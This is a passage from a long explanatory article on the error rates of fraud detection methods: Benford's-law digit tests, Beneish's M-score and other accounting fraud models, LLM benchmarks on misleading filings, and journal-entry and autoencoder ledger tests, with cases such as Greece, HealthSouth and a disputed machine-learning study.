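| 10,000 | 0.0023 | practically none | 4% |

For long lists, the thresholds have the opposite problem and can miss false numbers. When Cano-Rodríguez simulated lists of 100,000 numbers and gave a quarter of the numbers evenly spread first digits, the average MAD was 0.0149, which still counts as marginally acceptable. The students' amounts would be even harder to catch because they were closer to the law. If half the amounts in a list were theirs and the other half fit the law exactly, the MAD would be 0.0095, which counts as acceptable conformity.

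Barney and Schulzke (2016), in *Moderating “Cry Wolf” Events with Excess MAD in Benford's Law Research*, proposed a simple correction. They subtract the MAD that an honest list of the same length would have on average, and call the result the excess MAD:

excess MAD = MAD − 0.235/√N

A genuine list of 100 amounts then has an excess MAD of around zero instead of a failing score. Cerqueti and Lupi divide the excess by its standard deviation, which gives a statistical test with a known false positive rate. But a short list still contains little information, so at N = 100, about 43% of the amounts would need evenly spread first digits for the average MAD to reach the 5% threshold. When lists are short, excess MAD therefore avoids wrongly flagging honest suppliers but also misses most falsifiers.

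For long lists, Cerqueti and Lupi recommend asking how large a departure from Benford's law the data support, as well as whether there is one. They tried this on six large data sets, including star distances, the populations of American towns and nearly a million payments by the state of Oklahoma. The first digits of all six failed the excess MAD test, but the departures were smaller than 0.01, a reference value they derived from Nigrini's thresholds. They judged these departures unimportant in practice. The reference value is a matter of judgement, as they acknowledge, so careful analysts could reach different verdicts on the same list.

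### Honest records that do not fit

These error rates all assume that honest records follow the law exactly, apart from chance, but often they do not. Druică, Oancea and Vâlsan (2018), in *Benford's law and the limits of digit analysis*, tested the first two digits of aggregated annual bank account balances over 14 years. The data had arisen naturally and seemed to be the kind that should follow the law, but the results ranged from marginal conformity to marginal nonconformity. They concluded that each kind of data has its own usual level of conformity, depending on the process that produces it.

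Some of the lists in Benford's own data do not fit his law. Cano-Rodríguez recalculated the statistics for the 20 data sets in Benford's 1938 paper. The 3,259 population figures have a χ² of 119, as far from the law as a list in which about 30% of the numbers had evenly spread first digits. This deviation presumably did not come from invented figures.

The first two digits of the Oklahoma payments deviated from Benford's law much more than the first digit alone. Cerqueti and Lupi traced this to round amounts, which produced too many numbers beginning with 10, 15, 20 or 25. The list was still marginally acceptable under Nigrini's threshold for two digits, a result that Cerqueti and Lupi call misleading. Using the thresholds obscured a real pattern, but the pattern was not evidence of fraud, because officials might well have good reasons to approve round grants and fees.

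It would be better to compare a supplier's list with honest lists of the same kind than with Benford's law. For example, a ministry might compare one hospital's claims with those of similar hospitals. Comparing a hospital's claims with its own earlier ones is riskier, because a hospital that has always falsified its claims will look normal.

Company accounts are even harder to test, because each has only about a hundred usable figures. Dan Amiram, Zahn Bozanic and Ethan Rouen reported in 2015 that 86% of annual company accounts conformed to Benford's law, and their measure of divergence from it became a popular indicator of the quality of accounts. But most accounts passed because the test was weak. Cano-Rodríguez points out that the accounts had an average of 125 figures, and that the test would usually pass a list of that length even if more than a third of it were contaminated.

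In *Divergence from Benford's law fails to measure financial statement accuracy*, Cano-Rodríguez, Núñez-Nickel and Licerán-Gutiérrez (2025) found that company accounts follow the law much less than earlier studies had reported. Either an implausibly large share of companies misreport many of their figures or accurate accounts do not follow the law. They also showed that manipulation can raise the divergence, lower it or leave it unchanged. If the wholesaler in the previous section raised its receivables from 40 to 60, a 6 would replace a 4, and whether that moved the accounts closer to the law would depend on how many 4s and 6s they already had. Raising them to 49 would not change the first digit. For much the same reason, an article in the *Journal of Accountancy* recommends testing the first two digits of ledger entries.

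An LLM that can run code will do this arithmetic correctly. It is harder to decide whether the list is long enough and whether honest data of that kind follow the law. Most of the models in Panda's test of accounts misjudged a similar question when they treated partial lists as complete. An agent that applied Nigrini's textbook cutoff of 0.015 to clinics with 100 payments each would flag almost all of them.

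### False amounts among real ones

Because few falsifiers invent a whole list, Linville mixed the students' 2,525 amounts with increasing numbers of clean ones that he had constructed to fit the law exactly. He tested each digit in the first four places separately, and the first two digits together. He counted a statistically significant deviation in even one digit as a detection.

At the 5% significance level, the tests still detected the false amounts when one in seven amounts was false, but not when one in eight was false in a list of 20,200. At the looser 10% level, they missed the false amounts when one in ten was false in a list of 25,250. Linville then made ten new lists, each with 1,000 false amounts and 7,000 clean ones, and the tests missed the false amounts in all ten.

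Adding clean amounts leaves the surplus of a digit unchanged but increases the chance variation that hides it. The students began about 62 too many amounts with a 7. In a list of 20,200 amounts, about 1,171 should begin with a 7, and chance alone typically moves that count by 33 in either direction, so a surplus of 62 is just short of significance. For the same reason, the students' χ² of 100 falls to 12.5, below the significance threshold of 15.5.

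The experiment is somewhat unrealistic because no honest list fits the law exactly. In a real list, chance would sometimes add to the surplus of 7s and sometimes hide it, so the tests would catch some of these lists but also flag many honest ones. Linville ran 39 single-digit tests on each list, and at the 5% level an honest list that varied by chance would fail about two of them on average. He did not measure false positives, arguing that such a weak test was unlikely to produce them. But a weak test can still produce false positives if it flags lists nearly at random.

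Linville notes that real falsifiers might be easier to catch in one respect. Each student invented 25 amounts in one sitting and could look back over them to avoid obvious repetition, while an employee who invents an invoice every week for two years is more likely to fall into habits.

### Greece's deficit figures

In the best-known use of the law on official statistics, published in 2011, Bernhard Rauch, Max Göttsche and two colleagues tested the economic data that EU governments had sent to Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency. According to Muller's *How Benford's law could have prevented the Greek disaster* (2011), they used about 130 figures per country per year over eleven years. The figures included total debt, the government's cash reserves and the pensions of retired civil servants. Greece's data deviated from the law more than any other member state's, and were especially odd in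 2000, just before the country joined the euro.

Greece had misreported its data. The European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) found that the authorities had submitted incorrect data, and recalled an earlier finding of misreporting before 2004 on 11 issues. In October 2009, Greece revised its 2008 deficit from 5.0% of GDP to 7.7%. It also raised the planned deficit for 2009 from 3.7% to 12.5%, though the Commission attributed that change partly to the economic crisis and to overspending in an election year.

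The test agreed with what investigators already knew, which is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been, and some country has to come first in any ranking. Harford reports that the data from Romania, Latvia and Belgium were also abnormal, while those from Portugal, Italy and Spain were not. The result for 2000 alone needs particular caution, because a list of 130 unfalsified figures has an expected MAD of 0.021. Combining all eleven years gives more than 1,400 figures per country and a much fairer test.

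A follow-up study by Rauch, Göttsche and colleagues (2014), *Deficit versus social statistics*, made a better comparison, between the deficit and social security figures of EU member states. Governments have a strong incentive to understate their deficits, since EU rules limit them, but less reason to misreport social security figures. In all but one of 27 member states, the social security figures were considerably closer to Benford's law than the deficit figures. The researchers read this as evidence of widespread misreporting of deficits. That may be right, but the two kinds of statistics could also differ for innocent reasons, such as the range of sizes they cover.

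Some of the problems in Greece would have been hard to detect from the digits. The Commission's list includes hospital debts and guarantees that the government had taken on. Leaving out a debt changes the totals but not the digits of the remaining figures.

The Commission said its ordinary checks had not settled the matter because European rules assumed that national statistics offices would cooperate in good faith and did not provide for deliberate misreporting. Eurostat, it said, also had no power to check the sources behind the figures. A flag in 2000 would at best have been a reason to ask for that power.

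### Falsifiers who know the law

A first-digit test is not hard to evade. Harford mentions that the monthly returns reported by Bernard Madoff, who ran a huge investment fraud, conformed to Benford's law, whether or not he intended them to.

Kazemitabar (2021), in *Double-Crossing Benford's Law*, proved that a list of invented numbers can follow the law and still have a chosen length, smallest value, largest value and average, within broad limits. Choosing the length and average also sets the total. This is possible because the law only fixes how numbers are distributed within each power of ten. It does not limit how many are in the hundreds and how many in the tens of thousands, and the total depends mostly on that.

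To demonstrate this, Kazemitabar invented a company with 1,320 income entries and 760 expense entries. Their totals came within about 3% and 5% of the amounts he had chosen in advance. Both lists passed the chi-square test, the MAD thresholds and a third test of conformity. Kazemitabar drew the entries at random, so they varied around the law as honest ones would. Looking for lists that fit the law too perfectly, which some researchers have suggested are suspicious, would therefore not expose them.

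Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues (2025), in *Robust inference under Benford's law*, looked for tests that still work when the falsifier knows about the testing. Their data come from customs, where traders may understate the value of goods to pay less duty. They assume that the trader makes the first digits follow the law but not the remaining digits. This is plausible if the trader has heard only of the first-digit test, or if legal limits on a declaration leave little room to invent the whole figure.

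The new tests look at what follows the first digit. For example, 3,470 can be written as 3.47 × 1,000, which leaves a remainder of 0.47 after the 3. Under Benford's law, small remainders are slightly more common than large ones, and about 55% are below one half, compared with 50% when someone picks the later digits evenly. One new statistic compares all the remainders with the distribution the law implies. Another measures departures in the later digits by subtracting the ordinary first-digit chi-square from a related statistic that uses every digit. Barabesi and colleagues combine the two and recalibrate the result to keep the overall false positive rate at 1%.

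Each simulated list had 500 declared values, and every test was set to flag 1% of honest lists. The table gives the recall of three tests for different ways of choosing the later digits.

| How the falsifier chose the later digits | First-digit χ² | First-two-digit χ² | New combined test |
|---|---|---|---|
| From evenly spread numbers | 0.9% | 4.2% | 55.9% |
| From amounts clustered tightly around one size | 1.1% | 45.1% | 99.6% |
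| From amounts spread more widely | 1.0% | 2.3% | 7.9% |

The first-digit test flags these falsified lists no more often than honest ones. The new test catches more than half of the lists in the evenly spread case, which is probably the closest to how people make up numbers. If 5% of lists were falsified, about 75% of its flags in that case would be correct. In the last row, about 30% would be correct, because the later digits of more widely spread amounts nearly follow the law anyway.

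The new tests cannot distinguish a list like Kazemitabar's, which follows the law in every digit, from an honest one. They would flag either about 1% of the time. They make evasion harder by requiring the falsifier to get all the digits right, but a computer can do that easily.

The tests also assume that honest traders' figures follow Benford's law. Earlier work by some of the same researchers supports this when a trader makes many transactions in many different goods, with at least one kind of good for every five transactions as a rule of thumb. Rounding can also cause false positives. When Barabesi and colleagues cut every value in honest lists to two significant digits, the combined test flagged all of the lists, compared with 1.6% at three digits. They correct for this by comparing each trader with simulated honest lists rounded in the same way, which slightly lowers recall.

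Barabesi and colleagues applied the corrected tests to two real traders whom customs investigators in an EU country were examining. Operator A had 290 distinct values, and its first digits matched the law well, but the new tests found a departure in the later digits that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. Operator B had 2,298 distinct values and also passed the first-digit test, but the combined test gave a p-value of 0.4%. Operator B made about 20 transactions for each kind of good it traded, so there was little reason to expect its honest values to follow the law. Its close match on first digits is therefore odd, and the departure in its later digits is hard to interpret. The researchers recommend closer inspection of both traders, but nobody has confirmed fraud in either case.

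## Fraud scores and trained models for company accounts

One company's annual accounts contain too few figures for a digit test to reveal much. A fraud score uses even fewer, but it takes account of what they mean by combining a handful of ratios that tend to shift when managers inflate profits, such as receivables relative to sales. The wholesaler's fictitious sale passed every consistency check, but it would have raised this ratio. A trained model works similarly, except that it learns from past frauds which figures matter.

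### The eight ratios of the M-score

Messod Daniel Beneish, an accounting professor at Indiana University, devised the best-known score, the M-score, in the late 1990s. He expected manipulators to be fast-growing companies with weakening businesses and aggressive accounting. CFA Institute's *Detecting Earnings Manipulation and Fraud* (2013) divides the score's eight ratios into four that detect manipulation and four that detect a motive for it.

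| Ratio | Calculation | What a rise can indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Days' sales in receivables index (DSRI) | Receivables ÷ sales, this year's value over last year's | Manipulation: sales that nobody has paid for |
| Asset quality index (AQI) | Share of assets other than current assets, property and equipment, this year's over last year's | Manipulation: costs recorded as assets |
| Depreciation index (DEPI) | Depreciation rate, last year's over this year's | Manipulation: writing down equipment more slowly to raise profit |
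| Total accruals to total assets (TATA) | (Net income − cash from operations) ÷ total assets | Manipulation: profit without cash behind it |
| Gross margin index (GMI) | Share of sales left after the cost of the goods, last year's over this year's | Motive: shrinking margins |
| Sales growth index (SGI) | Sales, this year's over last year's | Motive: growth that will be hard to sustain |
| Selling, general and administrative expenses index (SGAI) | These expenses ÷ sales, this year's over last year's | Motive: falling efficiency |
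| Leverage index (LVGI) | Debt ÷ total assets, this year's over last year's | Motive: pressure from lenders |

Beneish took a sample of known manipulators and innocent companies and fitted a probit model, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. It finds the weights that make the observed sample most likely:

M = −4.84 + 0.92 × DSRI + 0.528 × GMI + 0.404 × AQI + 0.892 × SGI + 0.115 × DEPI − 0.172 × SGAI + 4.679 × TATA − 0.327 × LVGI

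The normal distribution converts M into a probability that the company is a manipulator. In later work, Beneish and his colleagues flagged companies that scored −1.78 or higher. A score of −1.78 gives a probability of only about 4%, so under the model a company just above that cutoff is almost certainly not a manipulator.

Beneish designed every ratio so that a rise would signal more risk, but SGAI and LVGI ended up with negative weights. A company that takes on more debt therefore gets a slightly safer score, and an LLM that attributed a high M-score to rising debt would sound sensible but be wrong.

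### A manufacturer with slow-paying customers

Suppose a manufacturer's sales rise from 1,000 to 1,200, in thousands of dollars, while its receivables rise from 150 to 270. Receivables rise from 15% to 22.5% of sales, so DSRI is 1.5. SGI is 1.2. The company has total assets of 1,000 and reports net income of 100, but its operations bring in only 40 in cash, so TATA is 0.06. The other five ratios are 1, which means no change. The table compares this company with one whose receivables grew only as fast as its sales, to 180, because it collected the other 90 in cash.

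| | Customers pay as before | Customers pay more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Receivables at the end of the year | 180 | 270 |
| DSRI | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Cash from operations | 130 | 40 |
| TATA | −0.03 | 0.06 |
| M-score | −2.44 | −1.56 |

The slower company is above −1.78, so the score flags it. The model's probability of manipulation rises from 0.7% to 6%. DSRI and TATA each account for about half of the difference, because uncollected sales raise both.

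The M-score would be the same whether the managers had invented a customer, recorded January's sales in December, or won a large retailer that insists on paying after 90 days.

DSRI and TATA both depend on cash lagging behind profit. If the cash balance is false as well, the accounts show no lag for the score to detect.

### Precision when known fraud is rare

Beneish also tested the score on companies he had not used to fit it. According to the CFA Institute, the score had a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 7.2% in that test.

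The base rate is very low, at least for fraud that regulators catch. Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, examined 146,045 annual accounts of US companies from 1991 to 2014. SEC enforcement actions covered 964 of them, or 0.7%. At that rate, about 70 of 10,000 accounts would be falsified. The M-score would flag 35 of these and 715 of the 9,930 clean accounts, so its precision would be 4.7%.

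Beneish had investors in mind. He estimated that a manipulator's shares lose about 40% of their value in the quarter when the manipulation comes to light, while an innocent company's shares earn about 2% in a quarter. An investor who sells on every flag can therefore be wrong about 20 times for each time they are right and still break even, which is almost exactly the score's ratio of 715 wrong flags to 35 right ones. A bank that refused loans to all 750 flagged companies would harm each honest one far more than a missed 2% gain harms an investor, so it would need a stricter cut-off or a second test.

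The SEC does not catch every falsifier. If the true base rate were three times as high, precision would be about 13%, provided the score flagged undiscovered falsifiers as often as known ones.

False positives may also rise in economic downturns. *Using Beneish model to detect corporate financial statement fraud in Greece* applied the score to 25,468 Greek companies for 2011 and 2012, with a looser cut-off of −2.2. A third of them exceeded it, which the study calls a signal that they "are likely to be manipulators". Some may have been, but a company in which nothing changes, and whose profit all arrives as cash, already scores −2.48. Its score would rise above −2.2 if its customers took a fifth longer to pay and its gross margin shrank by a sixth, and both changes were presumably common in Greece during the debt crisis.

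Students at Cornell University used the M-score to question Enron's accounts a year before the energy company collapsed, and in 2017 the score flagged Kangmei Pharmaceutical, a Chinese company whose fraud lasted from 2016 to 2018. These cases are evidence that the score can detect fraud before a scandal breaks, but they don't show how many honest companies it flagged in the same years.

Dechow, Ge and colleagues (2011) built a similar tool, the F-score, from a much larger set of cases in *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements*. They examined 2,190 SEC enforcement releases from 1982 to 2005, according to Alpha Architect's summary (2015). The F-score uses seven variables, including changes in receivables and inventories and whether the company has issued shares or debt. It is easier to interpret than an M-score because it compares the company's estimated probability of misstatement with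 the average. A company with an F-score of 2 is twice as likely as average to have misstated its accounts, but at a base rate of 0.7% that is still a probability of only 1.4%. In the Foster School of Business' *Financial Profiling*, Weili Ge, one of the four researchers, modestly describes the score as something that might make an investor think twice.

### A learning algorithm and 17 relabelled frauds

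The M-score and the F-score both rely on ratios that accounting scholars chose. Bao, Ke and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Accounting Frauds in Publicly Traded US Firms*, instead gave an algorithm 28 raw figures from each company's records, such as total assets and inventories, and let it find the useful combinations. They used ensemble learning, which combines many simple models, in this case decision trees built one after another. Each new tree gives more weight to the cases that earlier trees got wrong. Honest accounts outnumber known frauds by about 150 to 1, so the algorithm uses only a random sample of the honest ones to train each tree.

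For each year from 2003 to 2008, Bao and colleagues trained the model on accounts from at least two years earlier and then scored every company. They counted how many of the 1% with the highest scores had falsified that year's accounts, according to the SEC. Over the six years, the top 1% contained about 350 accounts, and 16 of them were frauds, a precision of 4.5%. The model behind the F-score found 9, and picking the same number of accounts at random would have found two or three. At the base rate of the whole data set, those years would have contained more than 200 known frauds, so the model missed over nine in ten.

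The comparison between the two models turned out to depend on how the training data labelled frauds that lasted several years, as many do. If a company's 2001 accounts are in the training data as an example of fraud, a flexible model can learn to recognise that company in 2003 by its size and other lasting features, without learning anything about fraud. Bao and colleagues knew this and wrote that they had relabelled such earlier years as honest.

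Walker, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, found that the researchers had not done so for every fraud. In 17 of the 413 cases, including Delphi Corporation's fraud of 2000 to 2004, the data set lacked a year in the middle of the fraud because one of the 28 figures was missing. The researchers had given the years before and after the gap different identifiers, so their program treated one fraud as two and left the earlier years labelled as fraud in the training data. Ten of the model's 16 hits came from these cases. When Walker restored the original identifiers, the model found nine frauds and its precision fell to 2.5%, slightly below the older model's 2.63%.

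In *A Response to "Critique of an Article on Machine Learning"* (2021), Bao and colleagues replied that the two issues Walker raised did not alter their conclusions. They also retuned the model, but Walker pointed out in his *Rejoinder to the Critique of an Article on Machine Learning* (2021) that the retuned version found only 10 frauds. In 2022, Bao and colleagues published a correction that attributed the problem to a coding error. *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?* (Gow, 2022) compares the corrected results with the original ones.

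| Test years 2003 to 2008 | As published in 2020 | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds that the new model found in its top 1% | 16 | 10 |
| Frauds that the older model found in its top 1% | 9 | 8 |
| New model's ranking within the top 1%, compared with the older model's | 75% better | 13% worse |
| New model's ranking of all companies, compared with the older model's | 7.9% better | 7.7% better |

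The measure in the third row gives more credit to frauds nearer the top of the list. The last row shows the probability that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen honest account, which was 72% for the new model after the correction. The new model therefore still had a small advantage across all companies, but not among the few that an investigator would have time to examine.

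Gow argued that the journal should retract the article and perhaps publish a corrected version. The journal's inquiry ended in 2023 without a finding of misconduct. In *Journal of Accounting Research’s Report on Its Own Research-Misconduct Investigation* (2023), Klein complains that the inquiry never examined how the error came about. Klein edits the journal that published Walker's critiques, so he is not a neutral observer, but his complaint seems fair.

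Anyone using such a model on this year's accounts would also lack labels for recent frauds that have not yet been confirmed. The SEC took action over Delphi in 2006, so an analyst predicting fraud in the 2003 accounts would not have had a confirmed fraud label for the company's 2000 accounts. Gow notes that an earlier version of the study put the average delay between a fraud and the SEC's release at five years. A two-year gap between training and test data therefore still lets the model learn from labels that did not exist yet.

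The labels also miss some frauds. Gow found no SEC release directed at Enron itself, perhaps because the company went bankrupt so soon after the fraud came to light. A model trained on these releases learns which frauds the SEC pursues and treats all others as honest accounts. Bao and colleagues ended their main test in 2008 because enforcement declined from about 2009, which left more frauds undetected.

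A newer model is designed to forecast misstatements instead of detecting past ones. *Predicting material misstatements using machine learning*, published in *The Accounting Review* in 2025, reports that investors did better with the model's forecasts than with detection models. One of the model's most useful predictors was whether the company was foreign. This may well improve the forecasts, but two companies with identical accounts can get different scores because of where they are based.

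### What false accusations cost

Beneish and Patrick Vorst of Maastricht University compared seven fraud models by weighing the benefit of each fraud caught against the cost of each false alarm. An article from the Kelley School of Business, where Beneish teaches, gives an example of 10,000 companies, 60 of them fraudulent. The newer models catch 42 frauds but also flag 3,976 honest companies, 40% of the total. About 1% of the companies they flag are therefore fraudulent, compared with 0.6% of companies picked at random.

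At the error rates from Beneish's original test, the M-score would catch 30 of the 60 frauds and raise 716 false alarms. The newer models would then raise about 270 more false alarms for each additional fraud they catch. The M-score's recall was probably below 50% in the newer comparison, since the newer models nearly doubled its success rate, according to the article. Even with that lower recall, the extra false alarms would outnumber the extra frauds caught by more than 100 to 1.

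Beneish has an interest in this result, because he concludes that his own model remains the most economical for investors, but the arithmetic does not depend on his opinion. His explanation of why auditors avoid such models is also plausible. An audit firm has to investigate every company it flags. Beneish, who consulted for Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, says audit firms' lawyers were unwilling to use the models because they feared lawsuits over false positives.

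Common measures of accuracy hide this problem because they treat a missed fraud and a false accusation as equally serious errors. AI agents could make it much cheaper to investigate 4,000 flagged companies, which might make the work worthwhile for auditors. But many of the facts that would clear an honest company, such as a customer's confirmation of an order, are outside its accounts, so an agent that only reread the accounts would have no new evidence to test the suspicion.

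### Language models and misleading explanations

These scores and trained models use only the numbers. An LLM can also read the part of a company's annual report where managers explain the results. Liu and colleagues tested eight LLMs on this in AuditFraudBench, which covers enforcement cases against 84 companies.

In the first of three tasks, a model saw a company's original figures, its later corrected figures and the managers' explanation of the results, and had to judge whether the explanation was right. Five models answered all 34 cases correctly, and the other three missed one each. However, the explanation was misleading in every case, so a program that always answered "misleading" would also have scored 100%. A lender also would not have the corrected figures when a report first came out.

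In the second task, which is closer to what an adviser would have to do, a model read a passage from a company's filing and judged whether it was misleading. GPT-5.5 recognised 4.1% of the 294 passages as misleading. The best model, Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on, recognised 24.5%, and no other model reached 10%.

Every passage in this test was also misleading, so these figures measure recall but not the false positive rate. Qwen may be better at detecting deception, or it may just flag more passages whether or not they are misleading. GPT-5.5 missed 96% of these passages but flagged every clean set of accounts in Panda's test, where the prompt gave it a checklist. How readily a model flags a company seems to depend heavily on what it reads and how the prompt is worded.

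GPT-5.5 checked for false statements, but most of the passages were misleading because they left something out. MQ Associates, which ran medical imaging centres, had set aside too little for bills it would never collect in full. Its reported 2002 profit of $1.2 million was later restated as a loss of $3.7 million. The test passage included an admission that the company's number of centres had grown more slowly than the market. GPT-5.5 treated this as a sign of balanced reporting and classified the passage as not misleading.

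Probably no one could have detected the fraud from that passage, which contained nothing about unpaid bills and was partly fragments of a table of contents. An auditor would have asked for a list of the unpaid bills and their ages. The low scores are therefore good evidence that an LLM cannot detect fraud from an isolated extract, but much weaker evidence about how well it would do if it had the whole report and could ask questions.

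Some correct answers had little to do with the fraud. Premier Financial Bancorp, a bank holding company, had concealed losses and recorded fictitious loans. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash both classified its passage as misleading, but only because it gave total assets of $62 million alongside loans of $332 million. If those figures had agreed, the models might well have accepted the passage.

For the third task, the models read a description of the misconduct, drawn mainly from enforcement documents, and chose one of five types of fraud. GPT-5.5 did best, with 52% right. Always choosing the most common type, revenue timing, would have scored 37%. Some mistakes came from matching words. When the description of a newspaper group's inflated circulation figures mentioned "fictitious sales", GPT-5.5 chose revenue timing, although the false figures were not revenue. Some of the labels may themselves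 be wrong, since Liu and colleagues used a DeepSeek model to help classify the cases and checked only a sample by hand. The task also begins after somebody has uncovered the fraud.

LLMs also raise a version of the problem Walker found, because their training data may include news about famous frauds. *EDINET-Bench* (2025), which tests fraud detection on Japanese companies' filings, checked for this by giving models the financial tables and asking them to name the company. No model was right more than 5% of the time, which makes it less likely that they were remembering scandals when they saw only the numbers. The result is weaker evidence against memorization for American companies that are in the news more often, or for reports whose text identifies the company.

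Omissions are easier to notice when a report can be compared with others. *Do Fraudulent Firms Produce Abnormal Disclosure?* (Hoberg and Lewis, 2015) compared the managers' discussion in fraudulent companies' annual reports with what would be expected from similar honest companies. The fraudulent managers boasted more about good performance and gave fewer details about where it came from. These differences also predicted fraud in cases outside the data used to find them. An LLM that saw a company's report next to those of its competitors could look for the same differences. GPT-5.5 could not, because it saw only a single passage.

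### Companies that write for software

Beneish published his weights, so a finance director can calculate the company's M-score before releasing the accounts. The company reports every input itself, and several, such as depreciation, depend partly on judgement. A falsifier who knew about the test could check whether planned accounts would trigger a flag. It is hard to measure how many do this. Keeping a model secret would make its flags harder to predict, but also harder for an honest company to contest.

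There is better evidence that companies adapt their wording. In 2011, the finance scholars Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, which investors' software could use to judge the tone of company reports. Sean Cao, Wei Jiang and colleagues found in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023) that, after the list came out, companies whose filings attracted many automated downloads cut back on the listed words more than other companies did. They did not cut back in the same way on negative words from an older, general-purpose list.

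A word list becomes less useful to a detector once companies know about it and avoid its words. Most of these companies were presumably honest, and choosing gentler words is not falsification, but it has a similar effect on the detector. LLMs do not use a fixed list, but they have habits that a company could learn by testing drafts on them. For example, GPT-5.5 trusted the candid tone of MQ Associates' report.

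The lack of detail that Hoberg and Lewis found may be harder to hide. A falsifier can easily get an LLM to write a fuller explanation of a fictitious profit, but that explanation has to name customers, products or regions, which an investigator can check with people outside the company.

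## Finding false entries in ledgers

The figures in a company's annual accounts are totals of individual ledger entries, so a falsifier who wants to improve a total usually has to add false entries to the ledger first. The ledger contains far more data to test than the accounts do, but it also contains many legitimate entries that look unusual.

In double-entry bookkeeping, a clerk records each transaction as a journal entry with at least two lines, a debit to one account and an equal credit to another. The wholesaler's fictitious sale, for example, was a credit to revenue and a debit to receivables for money that no customer owed. Each entry usually includes the date of the invoice or receipt behind it, the time someone typed it in, that person's user name and a short description.

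### Rules that pick out entries

Auditing standards require auditors to test journal entries for signs of fraud. A journal entry test applies a set of rules to the whole ledger and lists the entries that match them.

| What the rule looks for | Why a false entry might meet it | Honest entries that also meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Entries made at night, at weekends or long after the date of the document | The falsifier waits to see how much profit is missing | Late invoices, year-end adjustments |
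| Round amounts | Someone made the amount up | Estimates, deposits, fixed fees |
| Two accounts that rarely appear together | No real transaction determined the accounts | Reversals, one-off events such as buying a company |
| Entries that a person typed in, not the sales or payroll system | Managers can order them | Corrections, cost allocations |
| Amounts just under an approval limit | A larger amount would need a second signature | Purchases that staff sized to fit the limit |

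Mark Nigrini writes in the Journal of Accountancy that managers would use manual entries to falsify accounts, because top management controls those entries. He also warns about "top-side" entries, which accountants make in a spreadsheet after combining the books of a group's companies. These played a large role in the fraud at the telecoms company WorldCom. Top-side entries never reach the ledger, so no ledger test can flag them, and Nigrini recommends checking every one.

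Rules that flag suspicious ledger entries produce long lists. Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data*, simulated a year of entries for a trader in garden tools and altered 573 of the 51,076. They then applied four rules that flagged the 1,000 largest entries, cash payments above €1,500, entries made ten or more days after the document date, and entries outside office hours. The rules flagged all 573 altered entries along with 10,019 clean ones, a false positive rate of 20% and a precision of 5%. The perfect recall is uninformative because the researchers altered only entries that the rules already flagged. The false positive rate is more informative, although it depends on how often the simulated staff worked late.

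### HealthSouth and the $5,000 threshold

HealthSouth, an American company with about 1,800 rehabilitation, surgery and diagnostic centres, overstated its earnings by at least $1.4 billion between 1999 and mid-2002, according to the SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* against five of its accounting staff. Each quarter, senior accountants compared the real profit with what Wall Street expected. They called the shortfall "the hole" and the false entries that filled it "dirt". Most of these entries raised revenue by reducing an account for the estimated share of patients' bills that insurers would not pay. Matching entries increased property and equipment, cash, inventory and goodwill so that the books still balanced.

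HealthSouth's staff knew that the auditors questioned additions to property and equipment only above a certain size. Michael Vines, who had worked in the fixed assets department, told a U.S. House committee in 2003 that the threshold was $5,000. His supervisor had him move ordinary expenses of between $500 and just under $5,000 into asset accounts, which raised profit by spreading the cost over many years. One manager's accounts sometimes took close to $80 million of false entries in a quarter, which would require about 16,000 entries even at just under $5,000 each. Nigrini, citing a former finance chief of the company, puts the total at half a million entries a year. The staff also varied the amounts from one centre to another, because identical increases might have made the auditors suspicious.

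A rule that flags large entries would have missed these entries, and a rule that flags amounts just below the limit would have caught only some of them, since the amounts went down to $500. But the entries left a trace in the totals, because the limit applied only to individual entries. By mid-2002, about a third of the company's reported property and equipment was false. Vines said that the auditors looked at individual costs instead of overall costs. A test of the first two digits might also have helped. When Nigrini added 49,000 invented amounts between $2,000 and $4,999 to 493,621 real ones, the surplus stood out in this test.

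The timing was also odd. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Information*, which set out criminal charges against four of the staff, dates the false entries to about the third week after each quarter ended. Diana Henze, who ran the program that combined the company's books, testified that managers had her reopen them repeatedly after the accounting department had finished. She could not recall the changes ever lowering profit. She described jumps in five quarters. If honest late corrections were as likely to lower profit as to raise it, all five would raise it one time in 32.

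In late 1999, Henze told Kelly Cullison, who ran the compliance department, about her suspicions and showed her how to search for the entries. Cullison found large amounts but could not tell whether they were legitimate because she had no access to the supporting documents. Her superior later told her that the case was closed. Even the invoices were not reliable evidence. When the auditors questioned one entry, a manager altered an invoice from another centre to support it.

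### Scoring entries by how unusual they are

Rules can only find patterns that somebody thought of in advance. An anomaly detector instead learns what is normal in a particular ledger and scores each entry by how far it departs from that.

One kind of detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Schreyer, Sattarov and colleagues (2017), in *Detection of Anomalies in Large-Scale Accounting Data using Deep Autoencoder Networks*, applied it to a year of real entries from each of two companies. They turned each line of the first ledger into a row of 401 zeros and ones, with a column for every value that occurred, such as each account or currency. The network squeezed the row into three numbers and then expanded those back into 401. Three numbers leave little room for detail, and training rewards a low average error across the ledger, so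 the network learns the combinations that occur often. If supplier invoices nearly always go to the same few accounts, it will rebuild such an invoice almost perfectly. An invoice booked to an account that invoices never use will come back wrong. The size of the mistake is the reconstruction error:

error = (1/K) × Σ (x_j − x̂_j)²

Here x_j is one of the K values that describe the line, and x̂_j is the network's reconstruction of it. Schreyer and colleagues combined this error with a measure of how common each value is by itself, to catch values such as a currency that appears only once.

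The first ledger had 95 planted false lines among its 307,457, and the second had 100 among its 172,990. The best network flagged 482 lines in the first and 1,080 in the second, including every planted one. Its precision was 20% on the first ledger and 9% on the second, and its false positive rates were about 0.13% and 0.6%. The four rules had a much higher false positive rate, 20%, on the simulated ledger.

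The comparison makes the network look better than it is, though. Each planted line contained a value, or a combination of values, that occurred nowhere else in the ledger, so it was certain to be unusual. The comparison also included only networks that had found every planted line, and an auditor cannot choose a network that way without already knowing which entries are false.

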